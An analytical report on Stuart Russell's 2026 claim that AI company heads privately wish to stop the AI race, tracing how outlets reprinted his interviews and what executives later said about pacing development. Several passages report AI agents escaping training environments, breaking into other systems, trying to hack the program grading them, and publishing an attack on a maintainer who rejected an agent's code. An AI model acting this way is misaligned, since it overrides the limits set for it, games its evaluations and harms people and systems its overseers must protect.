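# Stuart Russell's claim that AI company heads privately wish they could stop the AI race

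## What Russell said in New Delhi

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In February 2026, during a week of AI conferences in New Delhi, he spoke to the news agency AFP and the Indian broadcaster NDTV. He told them that the heads of the leading AI companies know the technology could be catastrophic and privately wish they could stop building it. He said that none of them can stop alone, so governments have to act.

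### Russell and his own position

Russell began a doctorate at Stanford in 1982 and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. Computer scientists know him best as co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, and some of the executives he talks about probably learned the subject from it. He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and has advised the United Nations and several governments. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) also lists him as a fellow of Wadham College, Oxford, and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. His 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, is about the problem of keeping control of AI systems.

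Russell does not want AI research to end. In The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), host Steven Bartlett asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in the field. "Not yet," Russell answered, because he still saw a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. In 2023 he co-signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he discussed on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast. In October 2025 he joined more than 800 people in signing a statement against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks, until someone can show how to do it safely. Shortly before the Delhi summit, he told Handelsblatt in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that the signatories had not meant the statement as a demand for a ban. He said they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches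 the full range of human mental abilities) to wait until its makers could satisfy scientists that it was safe and the public had broadly accepted it.

Russell says the executives wish they could stop. Taken literally, that goes further than his own policy, which would halt one line of development until its builders meet a condition.

### The summit and the race

The Indian government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Hubenko and Kapoor (2026), in *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* for the German broadcaster DW, reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would open it on Monday 16 February 2026 and that India was the first developing country to host the series. It was the fourth summit, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the largest. Perrigo (2026), writing in TIME, put attendance in the hundreds of thousands, including world leaders and the heads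 of AI companies. The three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements from the companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) lists Russell among the participants in a closed-door meeting in New Delhi in November 2025, which India's IT ministry had designated an official pre-summit event.

An AI race is a competition to build more capable AI before someone else does. Russell spoke about two such races in New Delhi, one between companies and one between countries. The main competitors in the first are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). The main competitors in the second are the United States and China. Fortune (2026) compared the contest with the Cold War, in which each great power built up its arsenal for fear of falling behind the other. Russell's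 remarks about what chief executives want concern the race between companies. Of governments, he said at NDTV's event that the United States, China and Russia all regard AI as "the linchpin of global domination". His account of the executives' wishes, even if accurate, does not apply to the race between countries.

### The AFP interview, 17 February

Katie Forster of AFP interviewed Russell at the summit on Tuesday. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is ‘Russian Roulette With Humanity,’ Warns Top Researcher* (2026), a reprint of the agency's story, bears the date 17 February, which was that Tuesday. (A reader who finds AFP's wording on NDTV's website is therefore not reading NDTV's own interview.)

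The full text appears in Courthouse News' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Russell said that each chief executive of the main AI companies, "I believe, wants to disarm". Forster paraphrased the rest of the sentence, writing that they cannot do so "unilaterally" because their investors would fire them.

Russell said that some of the executives had "said it in public" and some had told him privately. He mentioned that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction. Altman's statement is better evidence that executives see the danger than that they wish they could stop the race, since someone can think a technology might kill everyone and still want to be the one who builds it.

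Russell thought the responsibility lay with governments. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He said he had come to Delhi because "it really helps if each of the governments understand this issue".

### The NDTV appearance, 18 February

Russell made his second statement at a different event, the NDTV Ind.AI Summit, which the broadcaster ran with a body called the Startup Policy Forum. NDTV had announced the conference in advance for 18 February. The report of Russell's remarks dates them only as "today", but posts from the conference in the live blog of NDTV (2026) are also dated 18 February and place it at the ITC Maurya hotel. Russell's session was titled "Who Decides? The Question at the Heart of AI", according to a round-up of speakers' quotations by NDTV (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief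 global affairs officer, also spoke at the conference. Asked whether AI could slip out of human control, he described his company's view as "a little bit more" optimistic.

According to the live blog, Russell came to the subject after talking about chatbots that persuade children to kill themselves, and about companies that defend such products by pointing to the users they help. He said a psychiatrist who offered that defence would still go to prison. He then told the companies to "listen to your own conscience", and added that pretty much all the leading chief executives had admitted an enormous risk to humanity.

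NDTV's *“Chernobyl-Scale Disaster” Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell's next remark: "Privately, they will say, 'I wish I could stop'." Russell added that only Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said so publicly. He said he had heard "similar things in private from the other CEOs", one of whom thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case because it would make governments regulate. Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm AI might do.

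### Where the two versions differ

Russell told AFP that some chief executives had voiced the wish in public. A day later, he told NDTV that one had. The difference may be due to what he meant by "it" in the AFP interview. Several company heads have spoken publicly about the risk of extinction, so if he shifted from using "it" for the wish to using it for the risk, "some" is correct and the mention of Altman makes sense. If "it" meant the wish throughout, the two statements conflict. The NDTV statement is easier to check because it is narrower and identifies the executive by name.

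The two reports also differ on how many chief executives Russell says wish to disarm. AFP quotes him attributing the wish to "each" of them. In the NDTV remarks, he says "pretty much all" of them admit the risk, then says "they" have the wish, without making clear how many he means.

Wishing to "disarm" is also different from wishing to "stop". Rivals normally disarm together, so a government can sincerely want everyone's missiles scrapped while refusing to scrap its own first, and nobody would call it a hypocrite for that alone. "I wish I could stop" is about the speaker's own conduct and implies that the speaker is being prevented from stopping. An executive might well want everyone to disarm without having that second wish, and be content to carry on for as long as others do.

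The wording doesn't make clear how much restraint the executives have in mind. Stopping would end AI development, pausing would halt it temporarily, and pacing would let it continue more slowly. A chief executive who calls for pacing has not confirmed a wish to stop, though reports could easily present it that way.

### Five propositions

Russell's claim contains five separate propositions, and he did not support them all in the same way.

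1. The chief executives see enormous risk. This is testimony, and much of it is open to checking, because Russell was pointing partly to things the executives have said or signed in public.

2. They wish to stop. To AFP this was an inference, and Russell marked it as one with "I believe". To NDTV it was testimony at second hand: words that he attributed to people he did not name (Amodei apart), from conversations he did not date. Those people also knew whom they were talking to. An executive who meets a leading critic of the industry has some reason to sound troubled.

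3. Investors would dismiss a chief executive who stopped. In the February reports this rests on AFP's paraphrase alone. Forster put no part of it in quotation marks, and NDTV's article has nothing about investors. It is also a prediction. Russell gave no case of investors removing anyone for stopping.

4. No company can therefore stop alone. "Unilaterally" is Russell's word and "cannot" is AFP's. The proposition is an inference from the one about investors: if they would install a successor who carried on, the company would not have stopped, whatever its former head wanted. It could also hold for a different reason, that rivals would simply overtake a company that held back. Social scientists call a situation of that kind a collective-action problem: all would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone.

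5. Only governments acting together can halt the race. This is Russell's opinion, and AFP gave it mostly in paraphrase, writing that the onus rests on world leaders who can take collective action. The "together" is there. The "only" is not, in either report, though Russell had said it two months before.

Some of these propositions could be true while others are false. A chief executive could believe the danger is real and still want to win, which would make the first proposition true and the second false. Or the wish to stop could be sincere but the threat from investors exaggerated, in which case the executive would have more freedom than Russell suggests.

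### Earlier versions, July to December 2025

Russell had been developing the claim for some time. *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that he spoke of reducing "the arms race mentality" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. By December he was describing the executives' predicament in some detail.

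In the episode of The Diary Of A CEO released on 4 December, Bartlett asked Russell what he heard in private that the public would not believe. Russell answered that the executives "feel that they can't escape this race". If one of them announced that the company was giving it up, he said, "they would just be replaced", because the investors have put up their money to create AGI and reap the benefits. Russell makes the point about investors in his own words here, so AFP's paraphrase two months later looks faithful. He also described a second financial pressure, which would hurt a company even if its chief executive kept the job. When a company seems to be falling behind, people "move their money elsewhere very quickly".

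This interview also includes the missing "only." Russell said "the view is" that the only way to stop the race is for governments to intervene and hold it back until they can be sure it is safe. He did not make clear whose view he meant.

Whitworth's interview, from the same month, suggests an answer. Russell described a conversation with a chief executive he would not name. "Any one of us can't pull out," Russell quoted him as saying, and "only the government can put a stop to this arms race", through effective regulation. An executive inside the race therefore already held two of the five propositions, that no company can leave on its own and that ending the race takes government. This gives them some authority, since he should know his own constraints. But it means that Russell's analysis and his testimony are not independent evidence. The opinion is also convenient for the head of an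 AI company, because it makes the government responsible for the remedy.

Russell's February remarks differ from the account in Whitworth's December article. The unnamed executive in the article is frightened and feels stuck, but in the words Russell passed on he never says that he would like to stop. The main thing holding him back is the prospect that rivals would overtake his company, whereas AFP's sentence mentions only investors. Russell himself brought up investors when he and Whitworth discussed the October statement on superintelligence, which neither Altman nor Amodei had signed: "The investors are not going to tolerate anyone who has second thoughts about this." The explicit wish, "I wish I could stop", comes from the NDTV appearance.

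The December interviews also suggest that Russell had not heard the private views of every CEO. He told Bartlett that he had not spoken to Altman about the matter. He told Whitworth that he had not talked to Musk "for years" and did not know how Musk "ended up in the place that he ended up in". Altman and Musk head two of the handful of companies at issue. Unless Russell spoke to both between December and the middle of February, his claim about "each of the CEOs" must rest partly on their public statements or his reading of them, which makes the "I believe" in his AFP interview an important qualification.

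Russell also qualified the part about risk. He told Bartlett that the executives "all signed" the 2023 statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger, but "I don't think they feel it in their gut". (Whitworth says, more cautiously, that Altman, Amodei and others signed.) Russell thought that someone who had watched the first nuclear explosion would probably have become a pacifist, and that the people making the decisions about AI had not yet reached that point. This does not fit well with what he said in Delhi two months later. People who do not feel a danger in their gut may still say, when asked, that they would like to stop, but their wish is likely to be weaker than the phrase suggests.

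Whitworth collected some of the executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI: 25 per cent from Amodei, 20 per cent from Musk and 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell compared these with engineering practice. He reasoned that if society tolerates a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the tolerable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That multiple is rough. Pichai's 10 per cent is at least ten million times the chance Russell considers tolerable, though the comparison is inexact because the meltdown figure is annual and the executives did not tie theirs to a year. By either multiple, the executives' estimates are far above what regulators accept in other industries, which is what Russell means when he calls the risk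 enormous.

### After New Delhi

Russell returned to the theme within days, in a conversation dated 21 February 2026 with Shoma Chaudhury, the founder-director of the Indian forum Synapse. They discussed what the organisers call a "suicidal 3 trillion dollar bet" on superintelligence. In its published description of *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026), Synapse asks whether anyone, from Altman to Musk, is "capable of stopping". The question concerns the executives' ability to stop, which Russell had stressed in December, and does not address whether they want to.

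On Monday 4 May, Russell testified for Musk, one of the executives he had been describing, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, and he testified about the competition to build AGI and how it affects safety. His testimony did not address the legal question at the centre of the case, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

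By June his emphasis had moved to governments, in a Guardian column that the news digest in AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* (2026) summarised on 17 June. Russell took recent events at Anthropic as a warning, including reports of self-improving AI systems and of models able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. He called for licensing and minimum safety standards, which would bind a company whatever its chief executive privately wished.

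## How news outlets reported the statements

The coverage of Russell's AFP interview goes back to one article by Katie Forster, which other outlets reprinted or rewrote. Some sites changed the sentence about what the chief executives want, and one version attributed Forster's words to Russell.

### One sentence in four versions

Forster's quotation from Russell stops at the word "disarm". What follows is her summary, except for one word. With her own quotation marks, it reads:

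> disarm” but cannot do so “unilaterally” as they would be fired by investors

AFP's sentence gives dismissal by investors as the only obstacle to stopping. Courthouse News, Digital Journal, The Jakarta Post, Japan Today and the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder all printed it in this form. All five also kept a typing error in the next sentence, the article's only line about private conversations, which quotes Russell as saying "some of the told me it privately". Editors did correct other errors, such as AFP's "larges customer service" sectors, which Courthouse News changed to "large" and The Jakarta Post changed to "largest".

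In NDTV's reprint, the quotation mark after "disarm" is missing:

> disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally" as they would be fired by investors

In NDTV's version, Russell's quotation has an opening quotation mark at the start of the sentence but no closing one, so a reader cannot tell where his words end and Forster's begin. According to a notice under the story, NDTV's staff edited only the headline, but the typing error is also gone, and the line now reads "some of them told it to me privately". Software in the feed may have made the changes, or AFP may have sent out a later version that the other outlets did not use.

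Two days later, a personal-finance website closed the quotation in the wrong place. In Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026), the second mark comes after "investors":

> disarm but cannot do so 'unilaterally' as they would be fired by investors"

Market Realist presented Forster's paraphrase as Russell's own words. Its writer almost certainly worked from NDTV's copy, because both articles have the wording "told it to me privately" and an extra comma in a later quotation about AI replacing workers, and neither appears in the other reprints. The mistake gives a false record of what Russell is known to have said in New Delhi, though it does not misrepresent his opinion, since he had made the same point about investors to Steven Bartlett in December.

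Market Realist made a worse change in the next line. In AFP's text, Russell mentions the private conversations and then notes that "even" Sam Altman has spoken on the record about extinction. Market Realist's version says Russell was "referring to" Altman, which makes Altman look like one of the people who told Russell they wanted to disarm. Russell had told Bartlett that he had not spoken to Altman about the matter.

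In Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) ends the quotation where AFP does but lengthens the paraphrase to add a reason. He writes that the executives cannot disarm unilaterally "because their position would quickly be usurped by competitors", and that they would face "immediate ousting by their investors". AFP's article does not mention competitors in that sentence or say how quickly any of this would happen. Bove credits AFP with the interview and does not mention conducting one himself.

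The addition fits what Russell told Whitworth in December, that if chief executives try to leave the race or slow down, "they'll just get replaced", which could mean by another chief executive or by another company. Bove may have known Russell's views and filled in the argument from them. But investors and competitors are separate obstacles. If investors were patient, chief executives would not have to fear for their jobs, but their competitors would remain. Anyone who relies on Fortune will think Russell gave AFP both reasons, and Fortune had not changed the sentence by June. Bove also attributed to Russell the view that many of the executives "ignore or gloss over the risks", although in AFP's account they understand the dangers. Three paragraphs later, Bove himself described them as aware of the dangers.

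Other writers changed the sentence in smaller ways:

- Leaders MENA's *Expert Warns AI Arms Race Threatens Humanity* has investors who would "replace" the executives, which happens to be closer to the verb Russell used in December.
- An editorial in the Philippines, Visayan Daily Star's *Proceed with caution*, puts a full stop after "disarm", so that the wish stands as a complete statement. It ends by hoping that chief executives will know when to put humanity ahead of shareholders. On Russell's account they are not free to do that.
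- The European Conservative's *Top Scientist* (2026) keeps the threat of dismissal and leaves out the wish.
- Gairola (2026), in *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'*, also left out the wish. She wrote for the financial site Benzinga, which produced the piece partly with AI tools, and she took the AFP interview from a report in Barron's. In her version the executives "feel trapped by investor pressures".

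The phrase "pull the brakes" comes from Forster's summary of what Russell wants governments to do. The European Conservative and Market Realist both quoted it as Russell's own words, as happened with the line about investors. The phrase is poor evidence of whether he was asking for a slowdown or a stop, because braking can mean either.

### Headlines and openings

A web search for articles about Russell's two appearances finds fifteen with a visible headline, all in English. AFP sells its stories widely, so there will be other articles, but the counts here cover only these fifteen.

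None of the fifteen headlines mentions the executives' wish. Nine are about extinction, a threat to humanity or Russian roulette, but five of those nine reprint AFP's own headline, so the count overstates how much editors agreed. Only The European Conservative leads with the call on governments. Gairola's headline is about AI making people less than human. The headline on The Visayan Daily Star's editorial is so general that it would fit almost any subject.

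The other three headlines belong to articles about the NDTV event. NDTV put the Chernobyl remark at the top of the report that contains "I wish I could stop". Madhyamam Online's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* also leads with the remark, and follows NDTV's report point by point without crediting it. A second NDTV report, *We Are Losing Control*, leaves out the executives' wish. It opens with an AI agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a programming library, after he rejected its code.

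The appeal to governments appears more often in the articles' opening sentences than in their headlines. Forster's article opens with Russell warning that the race could wipe out humanity and "calling for governments to pull the brakes". Counting reprints of that article, nine of the fifteen articles mention the appeal to governments or world leaders in their first sentence. None opens with the company heads' wish to stop the race. It appears in the second paragraph of NDTV's own report and of the Leaders MENA article, the fourth of Market Realist's, the seventh of Fortune's and the eighth of AFP's. AFP used the interview again that week in a guide to the issues around AI, which The Standard in Hong Kong published as *Job threats rogue bots five hot issues in AI*. The guide's section on jobs quotes Russell on "human imitators" replacing workers.

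| Outlet | Headline leads with | The executives' wish | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, in Courthouse News | Extinction | "Disarm", quoted | Investors, in paraphrase |
| NDTV, reprint of AFP | Russian roulette | "Disarm", quotation left open | Investors, unclear whose words |
| Bove, Fortune | Russian roulette and extinction | "Disarm", quoted | Competitors and investors, in paraphrase |
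| Market Realist | Russian roulette | "Disarm", quoted | Investors, as Russell's words |
| The European Conservative | Call on governments | Absent | Investors, in paraphrase |
| Gairola, Benzinga | Loss of humanity | Absent | Investors, in paraphrase |
| NDTV, own report | Chernobyl-scale disaster | "I wish I could stop" | Not given |
| Madhyamam Online | Chernobyl-scale disaster | "Slow or stop", in paraphrase | Not given |

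Most of these outlets used Russell's claim as a supporting detail in stories about extinction, which may be why nobody pressed him on it.

### What the reports leave out

No article names a chief executive as one of Russell's private sources, quotes an executive replying to him, or mentions that a reporter asked a company for comment. Gairola's article comes closest, ending with remarks by Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but neither was answering Russell. Pichai was defending his company's spending, and Hassabis was describing what AGI might do for the world.

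Nobody combined the two interviews. AFP could not have used "I wish I could stop" because Russell said it the day after Forster interviewed him, but writers who published on 18 and 19 February could have. NDTV had both statements on its website, and a reporter who compared the two pages could have asked Russell which executives besides Amodei had publicly expressed the wish.

Five of the six articles that rewrite AFP's text also omit the line about private conversations, which is Russell's basis for the claim. Fortune, for example, reports that Russell believes the executives want to disarm but omits his statement that some of them told him so.

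Reports of Russell's NDTV remarks kept the word "privately" but applied it to different things. NDTV's report says that nearly all the leading executives have admitted the risk, and that they say in private they wish they could stop. An AI-generated summary above the article says instead that they admit the risks privately, and it calls public warnings "rare". Madhyamam Online also says that technology leaders acknowledge the risks in private. It makes the most important change by widening the wish from stopping to slowing or stopping, and it attributes the Chernobyl remark to "some executives", though Russell attributed it to one.

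### What the testimony can establish

As reported, Russell's claim rests on anonymous hearsay. It still carries some weight because Russell spoke under his own name, meets heads of AI companies, and had told Whitworth a similar story two months earlier. It is reasonable to accept that at least one head of a large AI company told him he felt caught in a race. It is much harder to establish whether that person would stop if he could, and how many others would.

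"I wish I could stop" appears in quotation marks, but Russell introduced it as what "they will say", so it is the gist of several conversations rather than a record of one. Without a name or a date, nobody can ask the executive what he meant by stopping or what he would have given up to do it.

A remark like this is weaker evidence the more likely an executive is to make it without meaning it. In an invented example, an executive who wished to stop would tell Russell so eight times in ten, and one who did not would say the same thing four times in ten, to be agreeable or to seem responsible. A reader who began at even odds that the executive wished to stop should then move to two to one, or about 67 per cent. If both kinds of executive were equally likely to say it, the reader should stay at even odds.

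Some critics of the industry would think it likely that such remarks are insincere. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while the executives grow very rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed. Their objection applies most strongly to public statements, which reach investors and legislators. A private remark has a smaller audience, but anyone who confides in Russell knows that he advises governments and gives interviews, and may expect him to repeat the remark without naming them.

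The repeated reports add less evidence than they seem to. All the copies of Forster's article amount to one source. The unnamed executives in Whitworth's interview and in Russell's remarks at the NDTV event both thought that only a Chernobyl-scale disaster would bring regulation. They are probably the same person, and the two accounts may well come from a single conversation. Russell says he heard "similar things" from others, but he gives no detail that would show how many.

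Russell's claim to AFP was about "each" of the chief executives, which is hard to support with evidence of this kind. It would be false if even one of them sincerely wanted to keep racing. Russell named only Amodei, so the others had nothing specific to deny.

The most direct corroboration would be an executive confirming the conversation on the record. Failing that, someone else might have heard the same wish from the same person, or a lawsuit might reveal notes and messages from the time. Actions that hurt the company would be better evidence than any of these, because an executive who only wanted to look troubled would have little reason to take them.

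In September 2026, seven months after Russell's claim, the heads of competing AI companies publicly called for restraint. Martin discusses these appeals in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. They make Russell's account more believable, but restraint is not the same as stopping. Martin also connects the alarm with a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers, so an executive who spoke up in September may have been reacting to those rather than revealing a wish he already had in February. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over whether to slow down together. Umoh (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the leaders who said AI could be catastrophic were still racing to make it more powerful.

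## What the company heads have said about slowing down

Only the people who were there can check what the company heads told Russell in private, but several of them have also spoken publicly about slowing down, in statements that are dated and can be quoted exactly. Most of the leading executives now say that AI should advance more slowly, usually on condition that their rivals slow down too, but none of these statements goes as far as a wish to stop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, has said he would support a pause if everyone joined it.

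### Who declined to sign in 2023

The question first came up in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Russell signed it, as did Musk, who founded xAI the same year. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

Hassabis has said that a moratorium would bind only the people who signed it, but could work only if the whole world took part, including China, and that nobody had said who would monitor it. He also thought a long pause might make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving while AI research stood still. When the pause ended, a lone programmer might have as much computing power as a data centre has now. He preferred a race among a few leaders who knew each other.

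Amodei gave a different reason three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing AI "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Working on their safety, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

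Two months after the letter, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed the statement on extinction that Russell later mentioned to Bartlett. Meta was the only major AI company whose leaders did not sign. All three men had declined to pause that spring, and they now agreed in public that the technology might kill everyone. Russell was right that they see the risk, but in 2023 they did not think it meant they should pause.

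### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

On 20 January 2026, four weeks before Russell's interviews in New Delhi, Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, chaired the session. Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years, and Hassabis expected it to take five to ten.

According to the transcript from the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get things right, and that this would take some coordination. Amodei told him, "I prefer your timelines," and a few minutes later added, "I wish we had five to 10 years." Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace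 and it would be very hard to enforce an agreement with them. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

Amodei described a different predicament from the one Russell did. He did not mention investors, and he thought he and Hassabis could settle the race between their companies, but he said he could not escape the race between countries.

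At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes longer to arrive, and either Hassabis or Amodei answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's speech-recognition transcript attributes the line to Hassabis, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, a newsletter published that week, attributes it to Amodei. The discrepancy matters little because both men had already said much the same thing.

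Hassabis went further on another panel. Transformer reported that when asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, he said "I think so" and added that it would need international collaboration. That condition is consistent with his earlier comment on the 2023 letter, that a pause is useless unless everyone takes part. It does not address his other objection, that chips would improve in the meantime, unless he was imagining a short pause or one that also covered hardware.

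Russell told NDTV in February that only Amodei had said publicly that he wished he could stop. This is hard to reconcile with what Amodei and Hassabis said at Davos. Both said on the same stage that they wanted slower progress, and Hassabis said it first. Hassabis also gave conditional support for a pause, which Amodei did not. Neither expressed a wish to stop altogether. Russell may have been thinking of something Amodei said elsewhere. The day before he spoke to NDTV, Russell told AFP that "some" of the executives had expressed the wish in public, which is closer to the record if he meant a wish to slow down.

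### 12 September 2026

The executives said much more after a summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their training environments and broke into other systems. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. OpenAI responded with a long post on safety policy. Then, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

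Within nine hours, the heads of four rival companies had endorsed slower development, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, an Axios article (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. About an hour later, Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through".

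The company heads endorsed pacing. Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, but added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on safety.

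Amodei said two things had persuaded him. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

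His plan had three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by letting in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. The second, limiting how fast AI advances, would require the other frontier companies in democratic countries to take part, and governments to help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He also limited how much American companies should slow down, writing in a passage Berkowitz quotes that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

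### Amodei's case against stopping

Amodei is the only executive Russell named, so his later essay is the most important evidence against Russell's claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that he still considered a stop or a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's word "infeasible" is consistent with Russell's claim that the executives cannot stop, but "undesirable" contradicts his claim that they wish they could. "Continue" further weakens Russell's claim because it means that Amodei, by his own account, already held this view before he wrote the essay. He did not say for how long, but nothing in the essay suggests that he wanted to stop in February and later changed his mind.

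Amodei gave three reasons for carrying on: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first depends on what others do, so if every company and country verifiably stopped, he would still have the other two. He seems to feel strongly about the benefits. In the September essay he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In Russell's account, the executives would stop if the others did, but Amodei's reasons suggest that he would not.

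In the same sentence he added that if he and his colleagues ever stopped believing that AI could be safe, "we would stop". This implies that Anthropic is able to stop, which Russell denies.

The essay could be consistent with what Russell says he heard. Someone who tells a friend "I wish I could stop" may mean that he wishes there were no rivals and no hurry, and Amodei's remark at Davos about wanting five to ten years was a wish of that kind. He may also say things in private that he would not publish, particularly in the month when his company first sold shares to the public. But if an executive can publicly deny a wish he holds privately, his public statements can't be evidence for or against Russell's claim.

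On 15 September, Amodei told the audience at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, that even if AI froze where it was, companies were getting only 5 or 10 per cent of its possible value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This makes a halt sound like a smaller loss than his essays do, though according to the same article he does not favour one.

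### Hassabis, Altman and Musk

Hassabis has been the most willing to go beyond pacing and the most insistent that everyone take part. His post on 12 September backed Amodei's direction but did not repeat his own conditional support for a pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI leaders beg*, that on 30 November he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. By then Hassabis was chairman of Google DeepMind rather than its chief executive.

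Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping. In posts on X quoted by ABC News, he expected progress to remain rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work such as monitoring has significant costs. He thought the costs were well worth it and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". A few days earlier, an OpenAI post signed by Chris Lehane said the company would support international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane's promise to help write rules under which development might one day stop falls well short of wanting it to stop.

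Altman also differs from Amodei on who has to act. Lehane said OpenAI would work with other frontier companies with or without government support. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies share limits on how capable AI may become. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Altman also said his company had slowed its internal development in recent months and that this had hurt its competitive position.

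Musk's statement on 12 September was three words long and unconditional. He later wrote that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time". He had already asked for a pause by signing the 2023 letter, and had then started a company to compete in the race. Berkowitz overlooked that signature when presenting the September endorsement as a shock because Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk's record is a good reason not to infer much about what executives will do from what they sign.

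Musk does not share Russell's faith in governments either. In an interview with The Economist in the summer of 2026, which ABC News quotes, he said officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release. He would rather let competitors test each new model for a week or two, since they have an incentive to keep one another honest.

### The executives who disagreed

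Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown on Tuesday 15 September. He wrote on X that every company has an incentive to go no faster than is safe, and that each can "take its own actions" to stay within that limit. The incentives he meant were legal liability and customers. He argued, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", meaning agents that do not do what their users ask.

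Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported on 26 September that Mark Zuckerberg thought a company with safety concerns could pause development. He gave the example of Meta, which had held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months while it worked on safety, without first asking competitors to do the same. He made the point in a post that named no other company and, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), came days after Amodei's proposal.

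Zuckerberg heads one of the main AI companies and has shown no public sign of wanting to disarm, so Russell's use of "each" in the AFP interview is doubtful unless Zuckerberg says something very different in private. He also contradicts Russell by maintaining that a company can hold back by itself. The example of Muse does not prove much, however, because Russell was talking about giving up the race, while a company that delays a product loses some revenue but can keep training its next model.

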